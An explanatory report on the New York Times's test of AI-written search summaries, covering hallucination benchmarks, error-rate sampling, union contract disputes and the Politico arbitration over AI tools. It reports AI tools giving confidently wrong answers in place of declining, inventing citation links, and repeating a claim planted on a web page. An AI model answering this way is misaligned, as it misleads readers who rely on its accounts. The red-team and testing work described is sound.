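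When the tools couldn't find the article, they generally gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining to answer. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. Some tools invented links or cited copies of the article on other sites. A licensing deal between the publisher and the AI company didn't guarantee a correct citation.

This test measured citation, so it doesn't show whether the tools would have summarised the articles correctly. Citation is also the easier task for a newspaper's own search tool. The tools' failure to decline to answer is more relevant, since a model that guesses at a missing source may also guess at a missing fact.

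All these systems search the open web and must choose among sources of very mixed quality. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sources in Oumi's test. Excluding such sources, as the Times's page does, doesn't guarantee good answers. DW's *ChatEurope* describes a chatbot that answers only from articles by a group of European news organisations and always cites its sources. The Decoder's *EU-funded ChatEurope news chatbot delivers outdated and incorrect answers* reports that in early tests the chatbot often gave outdated or irrelevant answers and cited old articles. Those tests produced no error rate, but ChatEurope's design is much closer to the Times's than Google's is.

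### Summaries of a supplied article

Faithfulness tests leave out the search. The tester gives the model a document and checks whether the output sticks to it.

Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, published a large test of AI summaries in late 2025. It gave each model more than 7,700 articles and told it to summarise each one using only the text supplied. A detection program then scored every summary between 0 and 1, and Vectara counted any summary below 0.5 as a hallucination, meaning it contained material the article didn't support. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, hallucinated in 3.3% of its summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%.

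The Times's summaries should be easier to get right than the ones in Vectara's test. Vectara deliberately made about half of its articles complex, including technical manuals, and the models made more mistakes on complex and long texts. Vectara also sells tools that detect and correct hallucinations, so it benefits from a test that is difficult for leading models.

Researchers connected with Vectara also built FaithJudge, which shows an AI judge examples of marked errors before it rates a summary. In the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), hallucination rates ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese open model, with GPT-4.1 at 11.9%. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), warns that both detection programs and AI judges still have trouble identifying hallucinations accurately. Their mistakes matter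 most when hallucination rates are low. If a detector wrongly flagged 3 in 100 good summaries, a perfect model would score 3%, almost the same as the best result in Vectara's test.

Google researchers found much higher failure rates in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). They had models write long answers based on supplied documents, and AI judges decided whether each answer was grounded in its document. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2%, which means it failed on about a quarter of its answers. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 36.2%.

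Length may explain much of the difference. Suppose every claim a model writes has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. An answer with 30 claims would then contain at least one unsupported claim 26% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰), compared with 4% for a summary with four claims. The 1% figure is made up for illustration, but longer answers do have more chances to include an unsupported claim. This favours the Times's page, whose summaries are only a few sentences long.

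Newer models can be less faithful than the ones they replace. In the same test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, about five points below its predecessor, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, nearly 20 points below GPT-5. Oumi likewise found that more of Google's answers lacked support after the upgrade to Gemini 3. One possible reason is that models with more knowledge have more to add. When Cheng and colleagues tested the models' memory for facts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 63.2%. AI companies have since released stronger models, which may do better or worse at this task, so the Times would have to test each new model before switching to it.

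Faithfulness tests also understate the errors that a reader would see, because the model always starts with the right document in these tests. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a search page retrieves outdated or irrelevant passages for 5% of queries, and the model misstates the passages in 3% of the rest. About 8% of summaries would be wrong (1 − 0.95 × 0.97), but a publisher that tested only the writing would report 3%.

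### Human writers and edited news

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by people with summaries by five AI models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The source texts came from five collections, including science writing and European law. Raters who didn't know who wrote each summary ranked the human one above the AI one 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. On five-point scales, people led by 0.17 to 0.51 points for faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT and Claude led on coherence.

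This combination could mislead readers, who may well take smooth writing as a sign of care. But the gaps are fairly small, and a fraction of a point on a rating scale can't be converted into an error rate. Some earlier studies had found AI summaries more factually consistent than human ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a method that counts anything that isn't in the source as a hallucination, including true background that a person added on purpose.

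None of these studies scored edited news articles in the same way. The Times's corrections show that edited articles contain errors, but not how often, because they cover only the errors that somebody noticed and the editors accepted. Articles are also far longer than search summaries. If each text were simply marked right or wrong, an article with a hundred facts and one misspelled name would count the same as a summary with four facts and a wrong death toll. A fair comparison would require editors to check both claim by claim, by the same standard. Without one, nobody can say whether the search page makes more mistakes than human journalists do.

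### What a small error rate means at scale

The Times hasn't disclosed how many summaries its page produces, so the figures here are invented. If it wrote 100,000 summaries a day and 1% were wrong, readers would receive 1,000 wrong summaries a day, or 100 if 0.1% were wrong. Most of the errors would probably be minor, such as a wrong date or a missing qualification. But if one in 50 of the 1,000 wrong summaries had a serious error, 20 people a day would read something seriously wrong under the Times's name.

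Editors could estimate the real rate by checking a random sample. If a share p of all summaries is wrong and the editors check n of them, the chance that they find no errors is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. So even if 1 summary in 100 were wrong, the editors would find no errors in almost 5% of such samples. If they find no errors in 300 summaries, they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, but they can't rule out a rate just under that. This limit is approximately 3 divided by n. The table applies this approximation to larger samples, assuming an editor takes five minutes to check each summary.

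| Summaries checked, none wrong | True error rate could still be | Wrong summaries a day, out of 100,000 | Editors' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | about 1,000 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 100 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 10 | 2,500 hours |

A single mistake among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

Checking 300 summaries takes little work and could quickly expose a bad system, but showing that a system is very good takes far more. The figures above also assume that editors catch every mistake in the summaries they check. If they catch only 80%, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2% even if they find no errors in 300 summaries. Summaries that match their source but are out of date, like the one of the Harbor Street fire, are especially easy to miss.

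A random sample will also consist mostly of common queries. If the worst errors involve private individuals whom few people search for, editors could check thousands of summaries without seeing one. They would do better to draw a separate sample of queries about named people, crime and health, and report its error rate separately.

### "Every time"

Jim Luttrell, a senior staff editor who chairs the Times Guild unit, told Tani that whenever companies had deployed AI summaries, "they have made embarrassing mistakes." The evidence mostly supports this as a claim about products. Google's Overviews and ChatEurope both produced plainly wrong answers, and Politico's AI summaries and The Washington Post's AI podcast also contained errors.

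But almost any product used at this scale would fit that description, as would a newspaper that regularly publishes corrections. A system that was wrong once in 10,000 summaries would be more accurate than anything in the published tests, but if it produced 100,000 summaries a day, it would still make ten mistakes. Luttrell's statement would be true of that system and of one that was wrong 10% of the time, so it can't help anyone decide whether the Times's tool is good enough.

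The Guild's better argument is that errors on the search page are hard to catch and correct. The Times would therefore need a lower error rate there than in its articles to keep the harm the same.

### Readers who try to make it fail

Random sampling measures how the page handles ordinary queries, but someone who wants to embarrass the Times will look for unusual ones and needs only one bad answer. By the same formula as before, a person who tried 300 different queries at random on a system with a 1% error rate would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one wrong summary. Someone who chose the queries carefully would need fewer.

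The page uses only Times articles, which protects it from planted web pages that can put false claims into Google's AI answers. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. A day later, Google's AI was repeating the claim.

Many misleading questions come from people who sincerely believe something false. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot caught the false premise. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign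 propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots also debunked most of the other falsehoods, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse. The Times's page looks more like those summaries than like a chatbot, so the chatbots' good results are only mildly reassuring.

A publisher can't prevent every bad answer of this sort, but it can have staff or outside testers try to provoke such answers before launch, as Spotlight PA did with its election assistant. It can also limit how many summaries one visitor can request.

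### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to show no summary when the evidence is thin. AI assistants rarely decline to answer. In the EBU study, they refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. The study also cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they gained web search. NewsGuard thought this was one reason they were repeating more false claims.

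A newspaper can be more cautious than a chatbot company. When a chatbot declines to answer, the user gets nothing, but a reader of the Times's page would still have the excerpts and links if there were no summary. Any published error rate should come with the share of queries that got a summary, because a system can lower its error rate by skipping hard queries. Vectara reports both numbers for this reason.

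Publishers can also exclude whole subjects. Based on the EBU results, they might start with developing stories, then add criminal accusations against named people because of the risk of harm. Readers would lose summaries of breaking news, which many of them would probably want. The software used to recognise excluded subjects would also miss some.

Visible links help only if readers follow them and the linked article supports the statement. Oumi's results show that publishers can't assume the article does. A link after each sentence is easier to check than a list at the end, and putting the article's date beside it would help readers spot old information. Software could also compare each sentence with its linked passage and remove any that didn't match, which would catch many writing errors but not retrieval errors.

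A button for reporting errors costs little and covers every summary readers see, including the rare ones a sample would miss. But people usually search for things they don't know, so many wrong answers will look fine to them. The most useful reports may come from the people and organisations the summaries describe. Editors could sort the reports using the error types in the toolkit the EBU published with its study, which include false statements, unverifiable sourcing and an over-confident tone.

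Someone then has to act on the reports. After ChatEurope's poor start, its developers told DW that a reliable chatbot needs continuous adjustment through user feedback, human checks and performance monitoring. On a search page, that would mean withdrawing the faulty summary, finding out whether the error came from the search or the writing, and adding the query to the set that staff rerun whenever the system changes.

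## Does the test break the paper's own rules on AI?

The test probably breaks the Times's rule on human review. The newspaper's editorial principles prohibit the use of generative AI in the newsroom "without human guidance and review", according to *Fighting the Machine* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article about AI and union contracts. No editor reads the search summaries before they appear. The company has a plausible defence, which is that a search page is a product and not newsroom work.

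The principles are company policy, not part of the Guild's contract, so the Guild can't ask an arbitrator to enforce them. It wants a rule on human oversight in its next contract. Journalists at Politico already had such a rule, and in 2025 they won a case over two AI tools that resemble the Times's search page.

### The rules

The Times publishes its principles on generative AI and gives its staff more detailed guidance. The company asks for human review and for employees to use AI "transparently" and "ethically". The Guild's AI subcommittee quoted both words in an April 2026 letter to management. It complained that staff got little guidance on what "ethically" meant and that the rules put the burden on writers and editors instead of company leaders, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Guild Slams Paper’s AI Policies as ‘Woefully Inadequate’*.

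The Times issued its staff guidance in February 2025, when it opened AI tools to its editorial and product staff. The guidance included documents and videos with editorial do's and don'ts, according to Semafor's *New York Times goes all-in on internal AI tools* (2025). eWeek's *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge* lists some of these rules. The newspaper encouraged staff to use AI for article summaries, brainstorming, news quizzes and social media posts. Staff could not use it to draft or significantly revise an article, to get around a paywall, or to make images or video for publication without a label.

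Freelancers face a stricter rule. After a string of AI controversies, the Times emailed them a reminder that everything they submit "must be the product of human creativity and craft", as Maggie Harrison Dupré reported for the technology site Futurism. They can't send in anything a generative AI tool has produced or altered.

### Does the search page comply?

The ban on drafting articles doesn't cover the search page, because a few sentences about existing articles aren't an article. The guidance even recommended that staff use AI for summaries, but they would see a summary before anyone published it.

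Transparency depends on whether the page labels its summaries as AI-generated, which the Times hasn't disclosed. The labelling rule that eWeek describes covers images and video, so a missing label on text might not break it, though an unlabelled summary would still be hard to call transparent.

The argument that the test breaks the paper's rule on human review is simple, since no journalist reads the summaries before the public does. James's statement to Tani was about improving search and didn't address the Guild's accusation, so management's side has to be inferred.

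Management could argue that the summaries are just another way of pointing readers to stories that editors have already reviewed, and that nobody at a newspaper checks each list of headlines and excerpts its search returns. That comparison is weak, because headlines and excerpts repeat words that an editor approved, whereas the model writes new sentences. Management could also point out that the principles, as CJR describes them, apply to AI "in the newsroom", and that at many companies a product team runs the search. But Tani describes the page as a test by the Times's news operation, which makes it harder to treat as something outside the newsroom.

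The Times could also argue that people do guide and review the tool, because staff designed it and editors may check samples of what it writes. Its AI team has used similarly loose language before, calling a random sample checked by editors "human oversight" in its article for IRE about Stet, the framework for scoring summaries. But in a newspaper, reviewing text normally means reading it before publication. The Times also hasn't said that editors sample the search summaries, so this defence may not fit the facts.

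A newsroom can write a rule that allows such a tool. *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), from the journalism training institute Poynter, makes an exception for AI text "published without prior human review", such as a chatbot's responses. The tools must have clear safeguards and draw on verified material, and the editorial team must monitor them regularly. A search page limited to Times articles could probably meet those conditions. CJR's account of the Times's principles mentions no such exception.

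The wording therefore favours the Guild. Management's best argument is based on the words "in the newsroom", and its strength depends on which department runs the page, which the Times hasn't disclosed. CJR was paraphrasing the principles, so neither side should base its case on those three words.

The Times could resolve the dispute by adding an exception like Poynter's. That would be more honest than stretching the meaning of "review", but it would also illustrate the Guild's main complaint, that management can rewrite the rules whenever they are inconvenient. Guild negotiator Isaac Aronow warned of this in March 2026. He told The NewsGuild that the Times wasn't yet publishing generated text on its website, and that management said it wouldn't but could change its mind at any moment. Management announced the search test about four months later.

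### The 2026 contract talks

The Guild's last contract covered three years and expired on 28 February 2026. After a bitter public fight over the 2022 renewal, management tried to start talks early by making its first proposal in October 2025, and the Guild responded in January, according to Axios' *NYT union tells management its AI standards are "woefully inadequate"* (2026). Management told the Guild that the proposal contained the strongest economic package it had ever put in a first offer.

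The two sides made little progress on AI. Aronow told The NewsGuild that the Guild presented its AI proposal at the first session and that management returned it at the second with everything struck out. Management instead offered language from the contract of the Times Tech Guild, a separate unit for the company's technology workers, that would create a committee to discuss AI. The Guild already had such a committee, which Aronow co-chaired. The Guild then added a version of the committee language to its original proposal. Management struck out most of that too and, by Aronow's account, inserted a waiver, which in a labour contract usually means that the union gives up its right to bargain over a subject. Aronow said management wouldn't admit during the talks that it was a waiver.

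The Guild gained a new argument from outside the talks at the end of March, when the Times cut ties with Alex Preston, a freelance critic who had used AI to help write a book review that included material from a Guardian review of the same book. The OECD's public database of AI incidents lists the case as *New York Times Fires Freelance Critic for AI-Assisted Plagiarism in Book Review* (2026). Preston told TheWrap that he had used the tool "improperly" and had missed the overlapping language. The Times called the incident a serious violation of its integrity and of fundamental journalistic standards.

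On 7 April, three members of the Guild's AI subcommittee, Aronow, Parker Richards and Lydia DePillis, wrote to the newspaper's leaders that its standards on AI were "woefully inadequate". They cited the review and argued that readers lose trust when the Times publishes AI-generated work, "intentionally or not". They also accused the company of often failing to disclose how it used AI in stories, and of sometimes crediting AI with Guild members' work. They didn't identify the stories, so outsiders can't check either accusation.

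The book review is weaker evidence for the Guild than the letter suggests. Preston was a freelancer, and the Times dropped him once it learned what he had done, so it did enforce its standards in this case. Editors presumably read the review before publication and missed the copied phrases, which are hard to spot without knowing the other review. A contract clause on human oversight would not have helped. The incident does support the Guild's request for clearer disclosure, since an editor who knew AI had helped write the piece might have checked it for copying.

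Managing editor Marc Lacey replied to staff the same day. He agreed that strong AI standards protected readers' trust but opposed putting restrictions into a multiyear contract. He also reported a tentative agreement on accommodation for disabled employees, which management had earlier tried to tie to its AI proposal.

On 16 April, Guild members carried newspapers stencilled with "REAL A.I. GUARDRAILS" into an all-company meeting. During bargaining on 27 April, management rejected or altered most of the AI proposals, including the one on human oversight, Aronow told CJR. In May the Guild's parent union filed a federal labour charge against the Times for refusing its requests for information about AI, according to NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026). It also filed separate complaints for the Tech Guild about AI monitoring of staff. A Times spokesperson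 accused the union of "slow-walking" the talks, according to Fox News' *New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms*.

Management announced the search test during contract talks in July, while the human-oversight clause was still in dispute. The Guild had been asking for protection against something that might happen on the news site, and was now asking for a clause that could stop a test already under way.

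On 17 September, Guild members protested outside the Times's 175th anniversary gala in Manhattan. Katz (2026) reported in *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala* that they handed fliers to guests while a truck with a digital billboard displayed messages about the contract. Luttrell said they were there to remind the executives that staff were "a crucial part of the company's success". The Guild later complained to management that a police officer or guard had warned protesters they could face arrest near the venue. In *PICKET SIGN OF THE WEEK*, an item in a labour history group's newsletter, Phillips (2026) gives the union's view that health care costs and AI protections remained the sticking points in late September.

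Neither side appears to have announced an agreement by early December 2026, and the Guild doesn't appear to have held a strike vote. By then its members had worked for more than nine months without a new contract.

### What the Guild wants

Only two of the Guild's AI proposals would directly affect the search page. One would require human oversight of any use of AI. Tani concluded that this would make the tool impractical, but that depends on what "oversight" means, and the published accounts of the proposal don't define it. If the final contract doesn't define it either, an arbitrator may have to.

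The other relevant proposal is disclosure. Aronow told The NewsGuild that the Times should tell readers when AI has generated text. A label on each summary would satisfy most of this, take almost no work, and not slow the page down. Practical difficulty therefore explains management's resistance to disclosure less well than its resistance to human oversight.

The Guild also wants journalists to be able to remove their bylines from pieces in which someone used AI without their knowledge. Politico's contract is broader and bars the company from using any employee's byline over the employee's protest. Byline rights would matter for the search page only if the summaries carried reporters' names, and nobody has reported that they do.

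Such clauses can change what readers see. McClatchy, a newspaper chain, uses an AI tool to repackage its reporters' stories for particular audiences. At its Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which has no union, these versions carry the reporter's name with a note about AI assistance. Reporters at its Sacramento Bee, whose contract has included AI provisions since February 2026, withhold their names from these versions, so the byline names an editor and says AI helped produce the story. "We don't want it to be done in our name, literally," Ariane Lange, a Bee reporter and union officer, told CJR.

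The Guild's most expensive proposal would put 22.5% of the revenue from deals that license Times work for AI training into a pool for unionised employees. If such deals brought in a hypothetical $10 million a year, the pool would be $2.25 million, or about $1,500 for each of 1,500 members. Aronow argues that journalists already receive a share when another publication, in Brazil for example, licenses one of their articles, but get nothing when the company licenses the whole archive. Lacey answered that Times journalists are among the best paid in the industry, and that licensing revenue has long helped pay for the newsroom. The search page would not add to the pool, because the Times isn't licensing its articles to itself.

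Management has made concessions elsewhere. It offered to guarantee that it wouldn't create a digital replica of an employee's voice, image or likeness without consent, and it addressed some of the Guild's concerns about AI in performance reviews. The old contract also had protections against automation and subcontracting, so Aronow wasn't asking for new language on job losses. Most terms of an expired contract generally stay in force under US labour law while the sides bargain.

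### Company policy or contract?

Luttrell told Tani that the company's AI policies are "meaningless" because management can change or even violate them as it likes. He regards the search test as an example. His argument would be the same even if the Times's tool made no mistakes, because management would still have been free to decide by itself that its rule on human review didn't apply.

The newspaper's standards had real consequences for Preston, and publishing a rule makes it embarrassing to break, so "meaningless" is too strong. Without the published principles, the Guild would have had no breach to complain about in August. But the rules mainly constrain writers, because management can punish them for a breach and they can only object if they think management has broken the rules.

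A union contract adds a way to enforce the rule. If the union believes the company has broken a clause, it can file a formal complaint, called a grievance. If the two sides can't resolve it, an outside arbitrator hears the evidence and makes a binding decision. The company can't change the clause on its own while the contract lasts.

Management objects to this. Lacey told The NewsGuild that it would be "imprudent" to add restrictions to a contract when AI and its uses change so quickly. Danielle Rhoades Ha, a Times spokesperson, told CJR that the company favours safeguards but wants flexibility. The objection has some merit. The last contract covered the three years from early 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old, and a detailed rule written then would probably fit today's systems badly.

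The argument about the pace of technology works better against detailed rules than against the Guild's main proposal, human oversight, which doesn't depend on a particular model or technique. The Times already presents oversight as one of its own principles. If the company can't commit to it for three years, readers have less reason to rely on it. Management may also fear that an arbitrator would read "oversight" more strictly than it does. That is a reasonable but separate worry, and the two sides could address it by defining the word.

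Management offered a much weaker commitment. Lacey and Carolyn Ryan, also a managing editor, told union members in late February that the company had given assurances that its use of AI "would be informed by" its current guidelines, according to Axios. A company can be informed by a guideline and still not follow it, so a breach of such a clause would be hard to prove.

Other newsrooms are having the same argument. ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative news organisation, published AI principles in March 2026 while it was negotiating its first union contract. It said it had sent them to the union's bargaining committee beforehand and received "no meaningful edits". Mark Olalde, a reporter on that committee, told Poynter (2026) that the union never had the chance to bargain over the policy, which he said included nothing on worker protections. Staff went on strike for a day in April, partly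 over AI. According to Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*, the main journalists' union in Italy also called two days of strikes after publishers refused to accept basic rules on AI. CBS and the local site VT Digger, however, had recently agreed to contracts with AI protections.

### The Politico arbitration

Politico's dispute with its union shows what an AI clause can do. The union, the PEN Guild, represents journalists at Politico and its sister site E&E News. Its first contract, published by the Washington-Baltimore News Guild (2024), took effect in February 2024 and has an article on AI with two important requirements.

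Politico must give the union at least 60 days' notice before it introduces AI technology that will "materially and substantively impact" its members' job duties, and must bargain over the effects if the union asks. The article allows Politico to adopt new AI technology, and if the two sides haven't agreed after 60 days, the company can go ahead with its final proposal, so the union has no veto.

The company also agreed that any AI that supplements or assists newsgathering must comply with Politico's standards of journalistic ethics and "involve human oversight". The oversight requirement is the stronger protection. The contract lets Politico change its editorial guidelines, so it could in theory loosen its ethical standards, but it can't remove the oversight requirement without the union's agreement until the contract ends.

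The first of the two disputed tools, Live Summaries, produced AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. Politico put the summaries near the top of its homepage without human editing. According to the union's account in Talking Biz News, one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's stylebook bars, and misattributed political actions. The union said Politico then quietly removed the errors instead of following its normal correction process.

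The other tool, Report Builder, was much more like the Times's search page. Politico made it with the company Capitol AI for subscribers to Politico Pro, its expensive policy service. A subscriber could ask about a subject and get a report of about 500 words, with a headline and citations to journalists' articles. The reports were based on Politico's archive, and no editor checked them.

Staff soon found bad reports. Tani (2025), in *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, reported that someone asked the tool what two fictional groups, the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, were lobbying Congress about. It answered that the weavers were worried about a data privacy proposal and that the plumbers supported a bill to stop taxing tips. The proposal and the bill came from real coverage, but the model had linked them to the fictional groups. Another report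 treated the overturning of Roe v. Wade, the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, as something that might still happen, although Politico itself had broken the news of that decision in 2022. This looks like the problem of outdated articles in the Harbor Street example, but nobody outside the company has established the cause.

The Times could defend its test as Politico defended Report Builder. Politico's leaders compared the tool to a search engine for the company's existing reporting and denied that it replaced journalists. The company told Tani that a customisable summary of its content was subscribers' most requested feature, that the tool was a work in progress and that early users were thrilled. Its product team had corrected some of the errors, including the one about Roe v. Wade.

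The union filed its first grievance in August 2024, the month of the convention, and the case reached an arbitration hearing on 11 July 2025 (MediaPost, *AI Fail*). At the hearing, management argued that experimental AI tools fell outside Politico's normal editorial standards (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*).

The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. He found that Politico had launched both tools without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). He also cited factual errors and missing context in Live Summaries and "glaring errors" in Report Builder. If accuracy and accountability are the baseline, he wrote, AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". This account comes from the union,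 but management didn't dispute it in public. In a message to staff, reproduced in Ponsford's *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (2025), Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its editor-in-chief, John Harris, said they respected the decision and would honour the contract. They added that the media landscape was changing and Politico had to adapt quickly.

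After the ruling, the two sides still had to negotiate a remedy. In May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The notice clause alone didn't require this, since Politico could have given notice, bargained for 60 days and relaunched the tools. But each tool would still have needed human oversight, and reports written on demand raise the same difficulty with oversight as search summaries.

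### What the ruling means for the Times

The ruling doesn't bind the Times. The arbitrator was interpreting one company's contract, and other arbitrators don't have to follow him even when the wording is similar. More importantly, the Guild has no equivalent contract clause for an arbitrator to rule on, even if it is right that the Times broke its own principles in the same way that Politico broke its contract.

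Even if the Guild had Politico's notice clause, its case would be uncertain. Times management told the Guild about the search test before it began, whereas Politico didn't tell its union beforehand. But the notice was shorter than Politico's clause requires, because management announced the test in July and the page was live by 23 August, at most 53 days later. The clause also applies only to technology that materially affects union members' duties. Covering a convention is plainly a journalist's job, but no Times journalist seems to have written summaries for individual search queries before the model did.

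The oversight clause would help the Guild more, but Politico's version covers AI that assists "newsgathering", and a tool that summarises finished articles for readers doesn't obviously do that. The arbitrator applied the contract's protections to Report Builder anyway, but another arbitrator might not. The Guild's proposal avoids this problem because it covers any use of AI.

Times management might argue that its tool is something like a search engine, or that it is an experiment. Politico described its own tool in both ways and still lost in arbitration. The arbitrator also found that human oversight was missing, even though product staff had fixed some errors after readers could see them. That suggests occasional repairs wouldn't count as oversight, but it doesn't settle whether a planned system of sampling, labels and prompt corrections would. The Times's summaries are shorter than Politico's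 500-word reports and may be more accurate, which could matter because the arbitrator put so much weight on errors.

The outcome gives both the Guild and management at the Times a reason to hold firm, because two short requirements led to the removal of tools that Guild members would dislike. Politico's contract runs only until 31 January 2027, so its managers will soon be able to ask for different wording.

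## Have readers used and trusted AI answers on other news sites?

Readers have asked other newspapers' AI tools tens of millions of questions, but probably only a small share of each site's visitors use them. Nearly all the usage figures come from the publishers or from companies that sell the tools, and none shows whether the answers lead people to read more or fewer articles. In surveys, most people are unenthusiastic about AI-written news, although those who use chatbots for news tend to trust them. Experiments suggest that an AI label lowers trust somewhat, especially among people who already trust the news.

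### Five tools built on a newspaper's own articles

In July 2024, The Washington Post opened Climate Answers, a chatbot limited to its climate coverage (Axios, *The Washington Post debuts AI chatbot*, 2024). In November it launched Ask The Post AI, which draws on articles going back to 2016. In its launch material, the Post asked readers to check the results against the published articles and acknowledged that no such tool can rule out mistakes (reproduced in Price, *The Washington Post Launches “Ask The Post AI”*, 2024). Ask The Post AI gives no answer if it doesn't readily find a relevant article, even when the Post has published one.

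By July 2026 the Post was extending the chatbot from some of its articles to all of them, according to Straight Arrow's *News publishers hope to beat AI chatbots at their own game*. The chatbot appears partway down a story and lets readers ask a follow-up question. A notice warns that "AI can make mistakes" and tells readers to check the sources provided. Straight Arrow's reporter couldn't get it to make anything up, but in an article about laid-off Voice of America journalists, it answered an unrelated question about who first walked on the moon. That was one informal test, and Tani had written in December 2025 that the tool could make basic errors.

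Arc XP, the Post's technology company, now sells the system to other publishers as Ask the News or Ask The Source. Arc XP's *Introducing Ask the News* (2026) lists controls for some of the problems a news archive creates. For instance, a publisher can leave out opinion articles and wire stories, or block questions that might damage its brand. Arc XP also treats a refusal to answer as a good result. Joey Marburger, the executive in charge of the product, says in Arc XP's *Ask the News* (2026) that unanswered questions show a newsroom what its readers expected it to cover.

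The Financial Times was more cautious about who could use its tool. It opened Ask FT to 500 users of FT Professional, its business service, in spring 2024, and to all FT Professional customers in April 2025. The tool searches about two decades of FT articles and cites the ones it uses. In FT Strategies' *An interview with Lindsey Jayne, FT Chief Product Officer*, Jayne says the company tells customers plainly that the answers are machine generated and not fact checked. Before the launch, FT journalists and other staff tested the tool for invented material, and an outside company tried to make it break its rules.

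USA Today uses DeeperDive, which the advertising company Taboola built. MediaPost's *Gannett Uses Taboola DeeperDive To Answer Reader Questions* reports that the newspaper tried it on about 1% of its audience before opening it to everyone in September 2025. The company puts its monthly audience at 195 million people, so 1% was nearly two million. Kara Chiles, who manages the product at USA Today, told Straight Arrow in 2026 that people routinely audit the answers and that the company would add DeeperDive to its local papers later in the year. The audits happen after readers have seen the answers, so they are closer to the sampling that Stet allows than to editing.

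For CJR's *Locally Sourced Chum* (2025), a reporter asked DeeperDive whether AI was good and got an answer that referred to its sources as "Article ID 5" and "Article ID 14". An advertisement about manifesting a seven-figure income sat above the links. On the day the actress Diane Keaton died, the tool was asked how she had died. It correctly answered that nobody had disclosed the cause, then added an unrelated tribute from Reese Witherspoon. A Taboola spokesperson pointed out that the project was still in beta, an unfinished version open to the public.

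In May 2024, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet launched Valkompisen, or "election buddy", a chatbot that answered questions about the European Parliament elections. Journalists checked likely answers during development and random ones afterwards. Martin Schori, a deputy managing editor, told CJR that it hadn't hallucinated, but he meant that nobody had complained, which is weak evidence of accuracy. Schori also recalled a reader who asked which EU country would be Gollum if the union were the Fellowship of the Ring. The bot chose the United Kingdom because it had left the EU. The answer was harmless, but an editor probably wouldn't have approved it.

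The newest of the five is Hamilton Search, a chatbot that the New York Post added to its apps on 11 August 2026, less than two weeks before Tani's report on the Times. The Post added AI-selected recommendations and a personalised news briefing at the same time. According to Axios' *New York Post launches "Hamilton" AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot draws on current and archived articles from the New York Post and its California edition, and new stories become searchable within seconds. The newspaper pays Google for the models, and Google doesn't get the archive to train its general-purpose models.

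All these tools generate their answers on demand, so no editor reads an answer before the reader does. Other news sites were already publishing answers this way when the Times introduced its first such page.

### How many people use them

Four of the five publishers, or their suppliers, have released a usage figure. *Washington Post's chatbot has received 'tens of millions' of queries* (Brooker, 2025) reported the Post's figure, which came from Arc XP's president, Matthew Monahan. A USA Today Co. spokesperson gave Digiday the figure for DeeperDive.

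| Tool | Opened | Reported use | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask The Post AI | November 2024 | "Tens of millions" of questions by October 2025 | Arc XP, which built it |
| DeeperDive on USA Today | September 2025 | More than 25 million questions, about 1 million a week | USA Today Co. |
| Valkompisen | May 2024 | About 160,000 questions | An Aftonbladet editor |
| Ask FT | Spring 2024 (trial) | 70% of testers tried it within a day of getting access | Financial Times |

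These totals are small relative to the sites' audiences. A million questions a week is about 4.3 million a month. If each came from a different person, about 2% of USA Today's 195 million monthly visitors would ask one. The real share would be lower, since some people ask more than one question.

Readers didn't think of many of those questions themselves, either. Chiles told Straight Arrow that most people who use DeeperDive click on a suggested question instead of writing their own. Adam Singolda, Taboola's chief executive, guessed in an interview with Press Gazette that fewer than 1% of people would use a chat bar with no suggestions. Singolda has a commercial interest in the suggestions because he sells them, but Chiles's account is consistent with his guess.

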